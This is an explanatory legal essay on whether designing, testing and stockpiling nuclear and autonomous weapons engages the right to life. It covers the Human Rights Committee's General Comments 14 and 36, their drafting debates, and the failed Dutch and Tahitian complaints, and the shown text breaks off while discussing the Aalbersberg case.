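# Whether preparatory development of dangerous technologies can engage the right to life in human-rights law

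## What does the right to life require, and who interprets it?

In international human-rights law, the right to life is the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life and to have one's life protected by law. Most disputes about it concern deaths that have already happened, such as police shootings, executions and deaths in prison. Since the 1980s, however, human-rights bodies have also treated designing, testing and holding nuclear weapons as a threat to life in itself, even when nobody has fired them. If that reasoning is correct, the right may also apply to still earlier work, and to technologies that are not weapons but could kill on a vast scale, such as advanced artificial intelligence. Whether it does depends on what the right requires of states and how much authority its interpreters have.

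The main text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a treaty that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1966 and which entered into force in 1976. Under the first paragraph of article 6, every human being has an inherent right to life, that right "shall be protected by law", and "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The article's other five paragraphs mostly concern the death penalty. Article 4 allows states to suspend some Covenant rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not the right to life.

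Three regional treaties also protect the right to life. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's life and permits killing only in a few listed situations, such as when force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights bans arbitrary killing, as the Covenant does, and requires the law to protect life, "in general", from conception. Article 4 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects life together with the integrity of the person, and complainants have invoked it over police shootings before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR).

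### How the Human Rights Committee speaks

Three short sentences leave a great deal open. Nothing in them settles what makes a killing arbitrary, or how much protection is enough. The body that fills the gaps is the Human Rights Committee, which consists of eighteen people whom the states parties elect by secret ballot for four-year terms. They sit in a personal capacity, so a French member does not speak for France. (The Human Rights Council, which people constantly confuse with it, is made up of states.)

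Two of the Committee's three main ways of stating its views are reviews of state reports and general comments. Each state must report on its own record within a year of joining the Covenant, and afterwards whenever the Committee asks. The Committee reviews each report and publishes its "concluding observations". General comments set out how the Committee reads a particular article. Their legal basis is a single clause in article 40, under which the Committee sends states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate". States may submit observations in response.

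The last route is the individual complaint. It exists only under the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that the General Assembly adopted on the same day as the Covenant. A person who claims to be the victim of a violation, and who has tried every available remedy at home, may write to the Committee. The members consider the written material from both sides in closed meetings and send out what the Protocol calls their "views". (States can also complain about one another under article 41, if both have accepted that procedure. As of 2024 none ever had.)

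The Covenant binds every state that has ratified it, while the Protocol binds only the states that have separately joined it, which are most of the Covenant's parties. A state can withdraw from the Protocol on three months' notice, but in the Committee's opinion no state can withdraw from the Covenant. A government can therefore leave the complaints procedure and still be bound by article 6.

Nothing the Human Rights Committee writes has the force of a treaty or a court judgment, but the Committee claims that its views are more than advice. Its *General Comment No 33* (2008) concedes that the Committee is not a judicial body, but describes its views as an "authoritative determination" by the organ charged with interpreting the Covenant. It argues that the duty to perform treaties in good faith obliges states to cooperate with the Committee, and that states must use whatever means they have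 to give effect to its views. This is the Committee's account of its own authority. The same document records that some states have rejected its views in whole or in part, including some that had participated fully in the proceedings, and that most states have no legislation for receiving the views into domestic law.

Concluding observations and general comments carry less authority than the Committee's decisions on individual complaints, because neither resolves a dispute between a complainant and a state. General comments still matter in practice because the Committee will follow their interpretation when it considers later state reports and complaints. Some states and scholars think general comments deserve much less deference than they get.

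### The duty to refrain and the duty to protect

The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* is the fullest modern reading of article 6. The Committee adopted it in 2018, after more than three years of work, to replace two shorter comments from 1982 and 1984. CGLJ's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life*, a short guide to the text, describes several rounds of drafts on which states, civil society, academics and national human-rights institutions could comment.

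Under article 2 of the Covenant, each state undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights in it. Respecting the right to life means that the state's own agents must not kill arbitrarily. The right is not absolute. A person who kills in genuine self-defence, using no more force than the attack makes necessary, has not killed arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee generally regards a killing as arbitrary if it breaks domestic or international law. A killing that domestic law allows can also be arbitrary if it was unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

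States have a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act, to ensure the right to life. They must have laws and other measures that protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private people and companies. A threat is reasonably foreseeable if the state knew or should have known of it. A state's performance is judged by due diligence, which depends on whether it made a reasonable effort given what it could have known, rather than on the outcome. In paragraph 21, the Committee asks states to take "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them".

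The Committee's examples go well beyond murder. States must continuously supervise private hospitals and transport companies. They should address industrial accidents where these are pervasive and prepare, where necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. These duties apply even when no one intends harm. Under paragraph 22, states must also regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad.

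A state is answerable for its own conduct when a government laboratory does dangerous work, and the duty to refrain applies directly. When a private company does the same work, the state is answerable for how well it supervised the company, which is not itself a party to the Covenant. Much of the most powerful technology now comes from private firms, so arguments about their work will usually have to rely on the state's duty of due diligence, which is less strict than the duty to refrain.

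### Breach without a death

Three early paragraphs of the General Comment matter most for work that has not yet hurt anyone. In paragraph 3, the Human Rights Committee insists that states should not interpret the right narrowly. The right covers acts and omissions that are intended to cause, or "may be expected to" cause, an unnatural or early death, and it includes an entitlement to live with dignity. The phrase "may be expected to" means that the right is not limited to deaths that have already occurred.

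Paragraph 6 seems to support the opposite view. The Committee defines deprivation of life there as "foreseeable and preventable life-terminating harm or injury", whether or not anyone intended it, and adds that this goes beyond an injury to body or mind, or the threat of one. Under that definition, a person who is still alive has not been deprived of life, even if they came close to dying.

Under paragraph 7, the duties to respect and to ensure the right to life both extend to reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life, and a state may violate article 6 even if nobody dies.

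The two paragraphs are consistent because they concern different sentences of article 6. The third sentence forbids arbitrary deprivation of life, which requires a death. The second requires the law to protect life, and a state can breach that duty even if nobody dies. Anyone who argues that a laboratory or weapons programme breaches the right to life before it has killed anyone is therefore relying on the duty of protection and on paragraph 7. Calling such a programme a "deprivation of life" would be a mistake under the Committee's own definition.

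The Committee's main authority for paragraph 7 is *Chongwe v. Zambia* (Human Rights Committee, 2000). In August 1997 Zambian police fired on a car carrying Kenneth Kaunda, the country's former president, and Rodger Chongwe, a lawyer who chaired an alliance of thirteen opposition parties. A fragment hit Chongwe in the cheek and neck, and a forensic expert who later studied the evidence for Human Rights Watch thought that a couple of inches to the left would have killed him. Zambia never answered the complaint, and the Committee accepted Chongwe's uncontested claim that the state had authorised lethal force without lawful reasons and that this force could have killed him. It found a breach of article 6 based on the obligation to protect his right to life, although the state's own police had fired the shots.

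The principle is therefore supported by a decision, *Chongwe*, and by the judgments of the European and Inter-American courts that the Committee cites beside it. But the facts in *Chongwe* are very far from preparatory work, because someone had shot at an identifiable man and come within a hand's width of killing him. The Committee has also said that states must investigate a serious risk to life even if the risk did not materialise, but it was again writing about the use of potentially lethal force.

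A later case, *Toussaint v Canada* (2018), goes further. Nell Toussaint, an undocumented migrant from Grenada, complained to the Human Rights Committee that Canada had excluded her from a federal health-care programme when she was seriously ill. The Committee found a violation of her right to life, even though she was still alive when she brought the complaint. The risk of death came from a policy rather than a weapon or an attack, but it was still a risk to one identified person with a medical record.

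### Engaged is not the same as breached

Lawyers say that conduct "engages" a right when the right applies to it, so that the state must answer for what it did or failed to do. Whether the state breached the right is a separate question, and treating the two as one causes a lot of confusion in arguments about dangerous technology.

Suppose a private company runs a dam above a town, and an engineer reports a serious crack to the ministry. From the day the report arrives, the danger is reasonably foreseeable, and the dam engages the right to life of everyone living below it. The state has probably not breached that right if the ministry makes the company lower the water, orders repairs and draws up an evacuation plan. If an official files the report and does nothing, the state may well be in breach even though the dam holds and nobody is hurt. Ignorance of the danger is no defence for a ministry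 that never sends inspectors, because the test includes what it should have known. But if a properly built and inspected dam collapses in an earthquake that no geologist had thought possible there, hundreds of people could die without the state breaching their right to life.

The same split appears in decided cases. Ioane Teitiota, a citizen of Kiribati, sought asylum in New Zealand in 2013, arguing that rising seas were making his country uninhabitable. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, records that the Committee accepted his complaint as admissible but did not find New Zealand's refusal clearly arbitrary or manifestly wrong. His claim therefore engaged Article 6 but failed. According to Climate Case Chart's *UN Human Rights Committee Views Adopted on Teitiota Communication*, the Committee reasoned that the risk must be personal and cannot rest on general conditions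 in the receiving country, except in the most extreme cases. Although that rule belongs to deportation law, a danger that falls on everyone equally does not fit it well.

Before Toussaint turned to the Committee, a Canadian federal court had agreed that her exclusion from the health programme deprived her of her right to life and security of the person. It nevertheless found no breach of the Canadian Charter, because it considered that denying cover to people who had chosen to stay in the country illegally was consistent with fundamental justice. The court and the Committee both thought her right to life was at stake, but disagreed about whether Canada could justify excluding her.

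If building something dangerous engages the right to life, the state therefore owes an explanation and a reasonable level of care, but the building does not necessarily have to stop.

### From research to use

A technology can pass through several stages. Research establishes whether something is possible, design turns the finding into a plan for a particular device or system, testing tries it out, and production makes it in usable form or quantity. These four stages make up preparatory development. Possession means holding the finished product, and deployment puts it where someone can operate it, as when a navy loads missiles onto a submarine. Threat and use follow. The General Comment's paragraphs on weapons have verbs for nearly all these stages, from "study" to "use".

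Real projects do not always follow this list. Engineers test prototypes before they settle a design, software firms rebuild a product while millions of people are using it, and some technologies, such as dams, have no stage at which anyone threatens to use them. Danger also does not rise steadily from one stage to the next. A virus can escape from a laboratory during research, and fallout from a nuclear test can sicken people downwind years before any war. In such cases the preparation itself does the harm, and a state's duty to control it looks much like its duty over the cracked dam.

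The right to life is harder to apply to work that hurts no one while it is going on. The danger lies in what somebody may later do with the result or, with some technologies, in what the result may do without anyone intending it. The policeman's shot came within a few inches of killing Chongwe, whereas a research finding may lead to a mass killing only after twenty years and a long series of decisions by other people, any of whom might stop. The question is how far back from use towards research the right to life reaches, and for which technologies.

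## What have human-rights bodies said about making and holding weapons?

The Human Rights Committee has addressed the making of weapons in two general comments. The first, from 1984, counted even the design of nuclear weapons among the threats to the right to life. General Comment 36 replaced it in 2018, so the 1984 wording is no longer the Committee's reading of article 6. The new text is firmer than the old one about using nuclear weapons but more guarded about making and keeping them.

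### The 1984 list

In paragraph 4 of *General comment No. 14* (1984), the UN Human Rights Committee ranks the "designing, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment" of nuclear weapons among the gravest dangers to the right to life. It adds that war, or human or mechanical error, could lead to their use. The Committee also says that the threat creates suspicion and fear between states, and that weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) absorb money that could meet economic and social needs.

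Only the danger of use bears directly on life, and it applies to some items on the list much more than others. A warhead on a missile can go off because a sensor fails or an officer misreads a screen, a risk that does not arise while the weapon is still a design. The Committee does not explain why it included designing. Presumably it thought that everything else follows from the design, but the same could be true of the physics that came before the design, and the Committee does not say how far back this reasoning extends.

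In paragraph 6, the Committee calls for the "production, testing, possession, deployment and use" of nuclear weapons to be prohibited and recognised as crimes against humanity. Unlike the earlier list, this one includes use and omits designing. The Committee gives no reason for the difference, so it may be loose drafting. As the text stands, though, the Committee treats designing a nuclear weapon as a threat to the right to life but does not call for it to be made a crime.

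The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 14 is best read as a warning about a danger to life, followed by a request for new law. In paragraph 6, the Committee writes that the possession of nuclear weapons "should" be prohibited, which it would not have needed to request if article 6 of the Covenant already outlawed possession. In paragraph 7, it appeals to all states to rid the world of the menace, including states that never joined the Covenant and over which it has no authority. The comment does not use the words "violation" or "breach".

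One could combine the 1984 list with the rule in General Comment 36 that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. If designing a nuclear weapon is a threat to life, it engages the right. This argument is reasonable, but the Committee has never made it, and General Comment 36 also replaced the 1984 list that it would rely on.

The law professor Roger Clark (2018) notes in *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk for an anti-nuclear lawyers' group, that the French and Austrian experts nearly broke the Committee's consensus even on the 1984 text before they gave way. He adds that counsel for Solomon Islands relied on the comment before the International Court of Justice, which gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in 1996, but the Court ignored it.

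### Threat or use, and everything before them

General Comment 36 covers "less-lethal" police weapons such as Tasers in paragraph 14, weapons of every kind in paragraph 65, and weapons of mass destruction in paragraph 66. The table sorts the wording of both comments by the stage it describes.

| Stage | 1984, para. 4 (nuclear) | 1984, para. 6 (nuclear) | 2018, para. 65 (any weapon) | 2018, para. 66 (mass destruction) |
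|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | – | – | study | – |
| Design and development | designing | – | development | developing |
| Testing | testing | testing | – | testing |
| Production | manufacture | production | – | producing |
| Acquisition and trade | – | – | acquisition, adoption, sale, purchase | acquiring, selling, transferring |
| Holding | possession | possession | – | stockpiling |
| Deployment | deployment | deployment | deployment | – |
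| Threat | – | – | – | threat |
| Use | – | use | use | use |
| Consequence | Among the greatest threats to the right to life | Should become a prohibited act and a crime against humanity | States must consider the impact on the right to life; conditional bar on some autonomous weapons | Threat and use are incompatible with the right; states must refrain from the other acts, and from use, "in accordance with their international obligations" |

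In paragraph 66, the Human Rights Committee condemns outright only the "threat or use" of weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear weapons. It calls both acts "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and adds that either may be an international crime. The condemnation does not depend on which treaties a state has signed. Clark points out that "incompatible" is stronger than "scarcely reconcilable", the phrase the International Court of Justice had used in finding that the use of nuclear weapons conflicted with the law of armed conflict.

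Under the next sentence, states must work to stop proliferation, refrain from developing, producing, testing, acquiring, stockpiling, selling, transferring and using the weapons, destroy existing stockpiles, and protect against accidental use. This list is longer than the one from 1984 and is worded as an obligation, with the verb "must". But it ends with "all in accordance with their international obligations", and the extent of these duties depends heavily on what that phrase means.

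Clark finds the phrase odd and asks whether it refers to customary law, which binds every state regardless of what it has signed, or only to the weapons treaties each state has ratified. France, for example, has nuclear weapons and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges it to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no date for giving up its warheads. It has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, which bans them altogether. Article 6 would not require France to destroy its stockpile if the phrase covers only obligations France has already accepted, but France would be in continuing breach if the phrase refers to customary law.

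The limiting interpretation is more plausible. The Committee's footnote to the sentence lists five treaties: the two just mentioned, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The test ban and the 2017 prohibition were not in force when the Committee wrote, so the footnote is hard to read as a list of duties that already bound every state. During the drafting, the Committee's chair had also told members that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons.

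On that interpretation, the sentence still has some effect. None of the five treaties gives an individual a body to complain to, whereas the Committee can ask a state about its weapons programme whenever it reviews that state's report under article 6. But which preparatory work is forbidden depends on the treaties, and the right to life adds another reason to obey them. For a dangerous technology that no treaty covers, the duty to refrain in paragraph 66 would forbid very little.

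The nuclear paragraph no longer mentions "possession", as the Committee's 1984 text did. This makes less practical difference than it appears to, because a state that possesses warheads usually has a stockpile of them, and the paragraph covers both keeping and destroying stockpiles. But those duties are subject to the qualifier, while the 1984 reference to possession had none. Clark is nearly right to describe the list of things to refrain from as essentially the list in the 2017 prohibition treaty, but the treaty bans both possessing and stockpiling nuclear weapons, and the Committee's list includes only stockpiling. The nuclear paragraph also no longer mentions "deployment", so a submarine on patrol with loaded missiles now comes under paragraph 65, which only calls for the state to consider the effect on the right to life.

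The word "threat" might still cover some possession of nuclear weapons. In Clark, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of papers by anti-nuclear lawyers, Ariana Smith defines a threat of force as a credible assertion, express or implied, that one state is ready to use force against another if some condition is met. She argues that having nuclear weapons is almost enough to make the assertion credible. If she is right, a state that keeps nuclear weapons and announces that it will use them if attacked could fall under the unqualified condemnation in the first sentence. However, the Committee did not define "threat", and the International Court of Justice had declined in 1996 to rule on the policy of deterrence. Smith's argument also requires both an assertion and a weapon to back it up, so a laboratory working in secret on a first bomb would not be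 making a threat in this sense.

Clark calls the Committee's 1984 language "less emphatic" than that of 2018. He is right about threat and use, but the comparison is harder for possession. In 1984 the Committee went further, calling without qualification for possession to be made a crime against humanity, but this was only a request. In 2018 it stated a qualified duty not to stockpile, which some states can probably meet without giving up any warheads.

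### How the nuclear paragraph took shape

Several members warned of the danger of a weaker text. Drafting began with a general discussion on 14 July 2015, according to UN Geneva (2018), and the Committee completed its first reading in July 2017 and began the second that October. Two rapporteurs, Yuval Shany and Sir Nigel Rodley, prepared the early drafts.

The UN Human Rights Committee's main argument about nuclear weapons took place on 5 July 2016 and is recorded in its *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016). Lazhari Bouzid said that the Committee should not replace paragraph 6 of the 1984 comment with something softer. Yadh Ben Achour wanted to go further and declare that weapons of mass destruction, "even their mere existence", were contrary to article 6 and a crime against humanity. Olivier de Frouville, who is French, said he would object to any retreat from paragraph 6. An earlier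 French member had nearly blocked that paragraph, though neither member spoke for France.

The chair, Fabián Salvioli, thought it would be imprudent to call possession a crime against humanity, and cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Víctor Rodríguez Rescia agreed that states should eliminate nuclear weapons but did not accept that merely having them was a crime. He thought the crime lay in how someone used a weapon, and that massacres with conventional weapons could also qualify. Photini Pazartzis was also wary of treating the existence of the weapons as a crime. Ahmed Fathalla took a middle position and did not object to calling possession a violation of international law, since so many states had ratified the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

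Yuji Iwasawa wanted the Committee to treat nuclear weapons separately from chemical and biological ones. He said it could take a firm stand against chemical and biological weapons because almost every state had ratified the conventions on them. The final paragraph covers all three kinds together, but its words about international obligations may limit the duty. If they do, the result is close to what he asked for, because nearly every state must refrain from developing chemical or biological weapons, while the duty concerning nuclear weapons varies by state.

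Members agreed much more easily to strengthen the condemnation of use. The draft had called the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "prima facie" (at first sight) incompatible with the right to life. Mauro Politi objected that this left room to find it compatible in particular circumstances. Sarah Cleveland and Pazartzis also wanted the words removed, and Shany agreed to drop them.

The wording on crime, by contrast, became weaker. The draft had said that the threat or use of these weapons "would in principle constitute a crime against international law". The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016) reports that on 12 July 2016 Shany presented a new version in which it "may amount to a crime under international law". He had given his reasons the week before. He said that some uses of weapons of mass destruction could be crimes against humanity, but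 that this did not mean every use was. The International Court of Justice, he noted, had mentioned cases in which using a nuclear weapon might not be unlawful, such as a strike with no civilian casualties. He also warned members against pronouncing on areas of law outside their mandate and reminded them that a text adopted by consensus required some flexibility.

Clark later asked whether "may" means that some cases are crimes and others are not, or that the law does not yet make them crimes. The debate supports both readings. Shany accepted the word because some uses are crimes and others are not. Politi accepted it because he thought customary law had not settled the question for nuclear weapons, though he saw no risk in calling the use of chemical or biological weapons a crime.

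The Committee left some of the paragraph in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording in a draft. Rodríguez Rescia had asked whether threatening to use weapons of mass destruction was itself a crime against humanity. Rodley replied that the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, was unlikely to address the point, and proposed bracketing the word "threat". The last sentence, on disarmament negotiations and reparation for the victims of nuclear tests, had two more sets of brackets. Shany said these were meant to get comments from states and others on the sentence's content.

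Clark and colleagues count 23 submissions on the 2017 draft from states and 107 from non-governmental organisations, besides those from academics, United Nations bodies and national institutions. Two groups of anti-nuclear lawyers asked the Committee to keep the bracketed "threat" and the reference to reparation, and it kept both. They also wanted states to take all necessary "lawful" measures against proliferation, presumably so that nobody could cite the right to life to defend an illegal attack on another country's nuclear plants, but the Committee did not add the word. According to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed states argued that weapons of mass destruction lay outside the Covenant altogether.

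The duty to refrain was older than these comments. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*, an unofficial press summary of the July 2016 meeting, describes a draft that already required states to abstain from producing nuclear weapons. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018), members agreed during the second reading in April 2018 to cover acquiring, transferring and selling as well, and to mention the 2017 prohibition treaty in a footnote. Some members wanted stronger language. Iwasawa, by then the chair, told them to keep to what the law was rather than what it should be, and not to create new obligations for states.

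The members who defended the 1984 wording won a longer list of forbidden acts but did not restore the unqualified demand about possession. The Committee probably left out "possession" on purpose, given the objections that Salvioli, Rodríguez Rescia and Pazartzis had raised in July 2016, although it may have thought that "stockpiling" already covered it.

The UN Human Rights Committee also moved the weapons paragraphs very late in the drafting. In the 2016 and April 2018 drafts they were among the introductory remarks near the beginning. In the final text they are in part V, which covers how article 6 relates to other articles of the Covenant and to other bodies of law. The Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) helps to date the move. On 24 October 2018 members went straight from the paragraph on armed conflict to the one on public emergencies, but in the text dated 30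 October the two weapons paragraphs are between them. A state could argue that the Committee put them next to the law of war because it meant them to be read together with the specialised rules on weapons. The move is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the words about international obligations.

### Any weapon, from study onwards

Paragraph 65 covers earlier stages of weapons work than anything the Committee wrote in 1984. States engaged in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of weapons, or of means or methods of warfare, "must always consider their impact on the right to life". The same applies when they deploy, use, sell or buy existing weapons. The duty covers every kind of weapon and is not qualified by any reference to international obligations.

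The Human Rights Committee took the four nouns from the law of war. Its footnote cites article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Paragraph 65 is less demanding, because considering a weapon's impact is easier than determining whether its use is legal. But it covers existing weapons as well as new ones, and it applies to states that are parties to the Covenant but not to the Protocol, such as the United States.

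The duty to consider in paragraph 65 is procedural. A defence ministry studying a new bomb breaches it if nobody there ever asks how many civilians the bomb is likely to kill, even if the bomb never gets past the design stage. A ministry that commissions a careful study, reads it and builds the bomb anyway has met this duty, though other rules may still forbid the bomb. Paragraph 65 does establish that the right to life is relevant to a weapon from the earliest stage, which is more than many states would concede. But "study" here means the study of a weapon, not every piece of science that might one day contribute to one.

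The Committee went beyond procedure on autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The Committee wrote that developing such systems "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It concluded that they "should not be developed and put into operation", in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to comply with article 6 and other applicable international rules.

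This is a conditional bar. The duty to consider lets a state go ahead once it has thought about the matter, but under the bar it should not go ahead until someone has shown that the weapon can lawfully be used, so unclear evidence is not enough. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the Committee did not find autonomous weapons incompatible with the right to life as such, and that it left room for those that can meet the requirements of article 6. The Committee also wrote "should" rather than "must", and it did not specify who has to establish that the use is lawful, or how. In practice, the government that wants the weapon will probably be the first to judge whether its use is lawful.

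The "and" in "developed and put into operation" is also ambiguous. The phrase could rule out only the combination, as in "You should not drink and drive," or each act separately, as in "You should not lie and steal." On the first reading, a state may develop an autonomous weapon as long as it does not field it before establishing that its use is lawful. On the second, the state should not even develop the weapon until then.

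The practical argument for the narrower interpretation, which forbids only the combination, is that engineers can hardly show how a weapon will behave in use before they have built and tested a version of it, so a strict bar on development could prevent anyone from meeting the condition. The wording of the paragraph, however, supports a bar on each act. The Committee uses the word "therefore" to draw the bar as a conclusion from a statement about the problems that *development* raises. The footnote also cites the 2013 report of Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial killings. As Gomes Beirão and Wouters explain, Heyns had recommended a moratorium on the development, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed an international framework for them. He had joined the Committee by the time it adopted the comment.

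The Committee probably meant to restrain development as well as deployment. The restraint could still be workable if it applied in stages, so that a state would have to stop when its own design studies or early tests gave no prospect of lawful use. But the text does not set out these stages, and a government can cite the word "and" to justify building a weapon before establishing whether its use would be lawful.

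The drafting history does not settle the point. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2016) summarises an early version of the paragraph, which concerned "lethal autonomous robotics" developed for military operations. Members could not agree on the paragraph's last sentence, and on 12 July 2016 the rapporteurs put it in square brackets. They also added a reference to peacetime, because police in Dallas had used a robot the previous week to deliver a bomb that killed a man who had murdered five officers. An officer controlled that robot remotely, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but its use showed that such machines would also be used outside the battlefield. The British government objected to the paragraph in its comments on the 2017 draft, as International Law Blog's *The UK and the Right to Life* (2017) discusses. The Committee adopted an amended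 version in April 2018.

Other human-rights bodies have dealt mainly with how such weapons are used. In its 2015 General Comment 3 on the right to life, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said that states should contemplate using new weapons technologies in hostilities, such as remotely piloted aircraft, only if they strengthen the protection of the lives of those affected. It also said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should remain under meaningful human control. A state could meet both demands after the weapon was finished, by limiting how its forces used it. Heyns called in 2014 for an approach to autonomous weapons that would cover policing as well as armed conflict, and for the Human Rights Council to take part in it. Ten years later, Gomes Beirão and Wouters found that talks on these weapons were still taking place mostly among experts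 on the law of war, which would not apply to a police force using the same weapon in peacetime.

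## Have complaints about weapons that were prepared but not used succeeded?

In its statements about nuclear weapons, the Human Rights Committee does not accuse any particular government. Between 1990 and 2005, thousands of people, nearly all of them Dutch, tried to use the 1984 statement to obtain a finding against a government. The Committee found their complaints inadmissible, so it never decided whether the weapons violated the Covenant. Courts in the Netherlands, Canada and Germany also ruled against people who objected to missiles or stockpiles. The reasons for these decisions vary widely, and only some bear on whether the right to life applies to such weapons at all.

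### The base without missiles

*Communication No. 429/1990* (1993) is the Human Rights Committee's decision in *E.W. et al. v. the Netherlands*, a complaint by 6,588 Dutch citizens. In June 1984 their government had agreed to host 48 nuclear-armed cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht if the United States and the Soviet Union did not reach an arms-control agreement by November 1985. They did not, and builders converted the base between April 1986 and November 1987. On 8 December 1987 the two powers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which cancelled the plan, and no cruise missiles ever reached the Netherlands.

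The complainants said the danger began with the construction of the base. They argued that a base ready for cruise missiles was a target, and thought it reasonable to assume that Warsaw Pact planners had already listed it as one. Their main authority was the Committee's 1984 general comment. They conceded that it did not express the Committee's view on individual complaints, but pointed out that it covered ways of preparing to use nuclear weapons as well as their use. They also relied on *Soering* (1989), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate a person's rights by exposing them to a real risk of ill-treatment, even before any ill-treatment occurs. Their complaint extended to other nuclear weapons in the country, such as artillery, Lance missiles and the weapons for F-16 aircraft.

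The Dutch government answered that a decision cannot violate anyone's rights unless it is carried out. It also called the complaint an *actio popularis*, a case that someone brings on behalf of the public without suffering personal harm. It argued that citizens' shared interest in avoiding an enemy's retaliation did not make each of them a victim.

The Human Rights Committee rejected the complaint because none of the 6,588 complainants was a victim. Article 1 of the Optional Protocol allows it to consider complaints only from people who claim to be victims of a violation. The Committee said a person can meet this requirement by showing that something the state did or failed to do has already adversely affected their enjoyment of a right, or that such an effect is imminent, for example because of an existing law or administrative practice. It found that neither the preparations for nuclear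 weapons nor their actual deployment violated any complainant's own right to life or was about to do so.

The Committee's reasoning is thin. It did not explain how near a danger must be to count as imminent, or reply to the argument from *Soering*, where the risk fell on one man whom Britain was about to hand over to the United States. But the number of complainants clearly did not matter, because the Committee accepted that any number of people may complain together as long as each of them is a victim. Nor was the problem that preparation comes too early, because the complaint about weapons already in the Netherlands failed the same test as the complaint about missiles that never came. A government that had deployed weapons was therefore in no worse a position than one that had only prepared a site for them.

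The Human Rights Committee also said that the complaints procedure was not meant for "public debate" about policies such as disarmament, a remark the Dutch government later quoted back to it. The Committee still went on to apply the victim test, which would have been pointless if the subject alone had been enough to exclude the complaint. The remark therefore does not seem to rule out every case about nuclear weapons.

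### Tests in the Pacific

A nuclear test is a more promising subject for a complaint than an empty base, since it can injure people without any war. On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out a series of underground tests at the Pacific atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. Three residents of Tahiti complained six weeks later, before the first explosion. They asked the Committee to request that France wait until an independent international commission had found the tests safe. The Committee declined at two successive sessions, and France carried out six tests between September 1995 and early 1996. The outcome of the complaint was the Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), another finding of inadmissibility. (The third complainant had left to pursue the matter before the European Commission of Human Rights, which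 rejected that case in December 1995.)

Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo feared that radiation would leak through the rock into the sea and reach people through the fish they ate. Their lawyer said there was some probability that the tests would cause more cancers. She conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, because cancers can take ten to thirty years to appear. France replied with geological arguments and measurements. It said, for instance, that in 1994 the level of caesium-137, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, was three times higher in France than in French Polynesia.

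France also argued that the tests did not engage the right to life, because article 6 applies only to a real and immediate threat to life that is to some degree certain. The Human Rights Committee did not rule on this argument. It had decided that the complainants were not victims, and said that it therefore did not need to address France's other objections.

The Committee reached that decision on the evidence, finding that the complainants had not substantiated their claim that the tests violated their right to life or put it under "real threat". (In *E.W.* the Committee had asked for an "imminent" effect, but it probably did not mean to set a lower standard in *Bordes*, where it cited *E.W.* as its authority and used both terms.) The complainants had also argued that the explosions would crack the atolls' limestone and make a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee noted that scientists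 disagreed sharply about this and said that it could not determine whether the claim was correct. In the same decision, it repeated its 1984 statement that testing nuclear weapons is among the greatest threats to the right to life.

A complainant with better evidence might therefore have had more success. If a fisherman could show that a particular test had raised his own radiation dose to a dangerous level, nothing in *Bordes* would stop him from qualifying as a victim. He would still struggle to complain in time to prevent the harm, because the danger is largely conjecture before a test, and by the time doctors can count the resulting cancers it is too late to prevent them.

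### Readiness to use nuclear weapons

Dutch campaigners tried again in 2005. Their complaint to the Human Rights Committee, *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), challenged the government's legal position that using nuclear weapons could be lawful in some circumstances. No building site or explosion was involved. The complainants argued that a state that takes this view, and is officially prepared to cooperate in using the weapons, puts many lives at risk, including theirs. They added that the "clear statements" in the 1984 comment should have some legal effect on complaints.

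They also asked the Committee to rethink what "imminent" means, arguing that imminence is of a completely different order when the subject is the use of nuclear weapons. They did not develop the point much, but it is a serious one. A missile takes minutes to arrive, so if people may complain only once a nuclear attack is imminent in the ordinary sense, they will not have time to do so.

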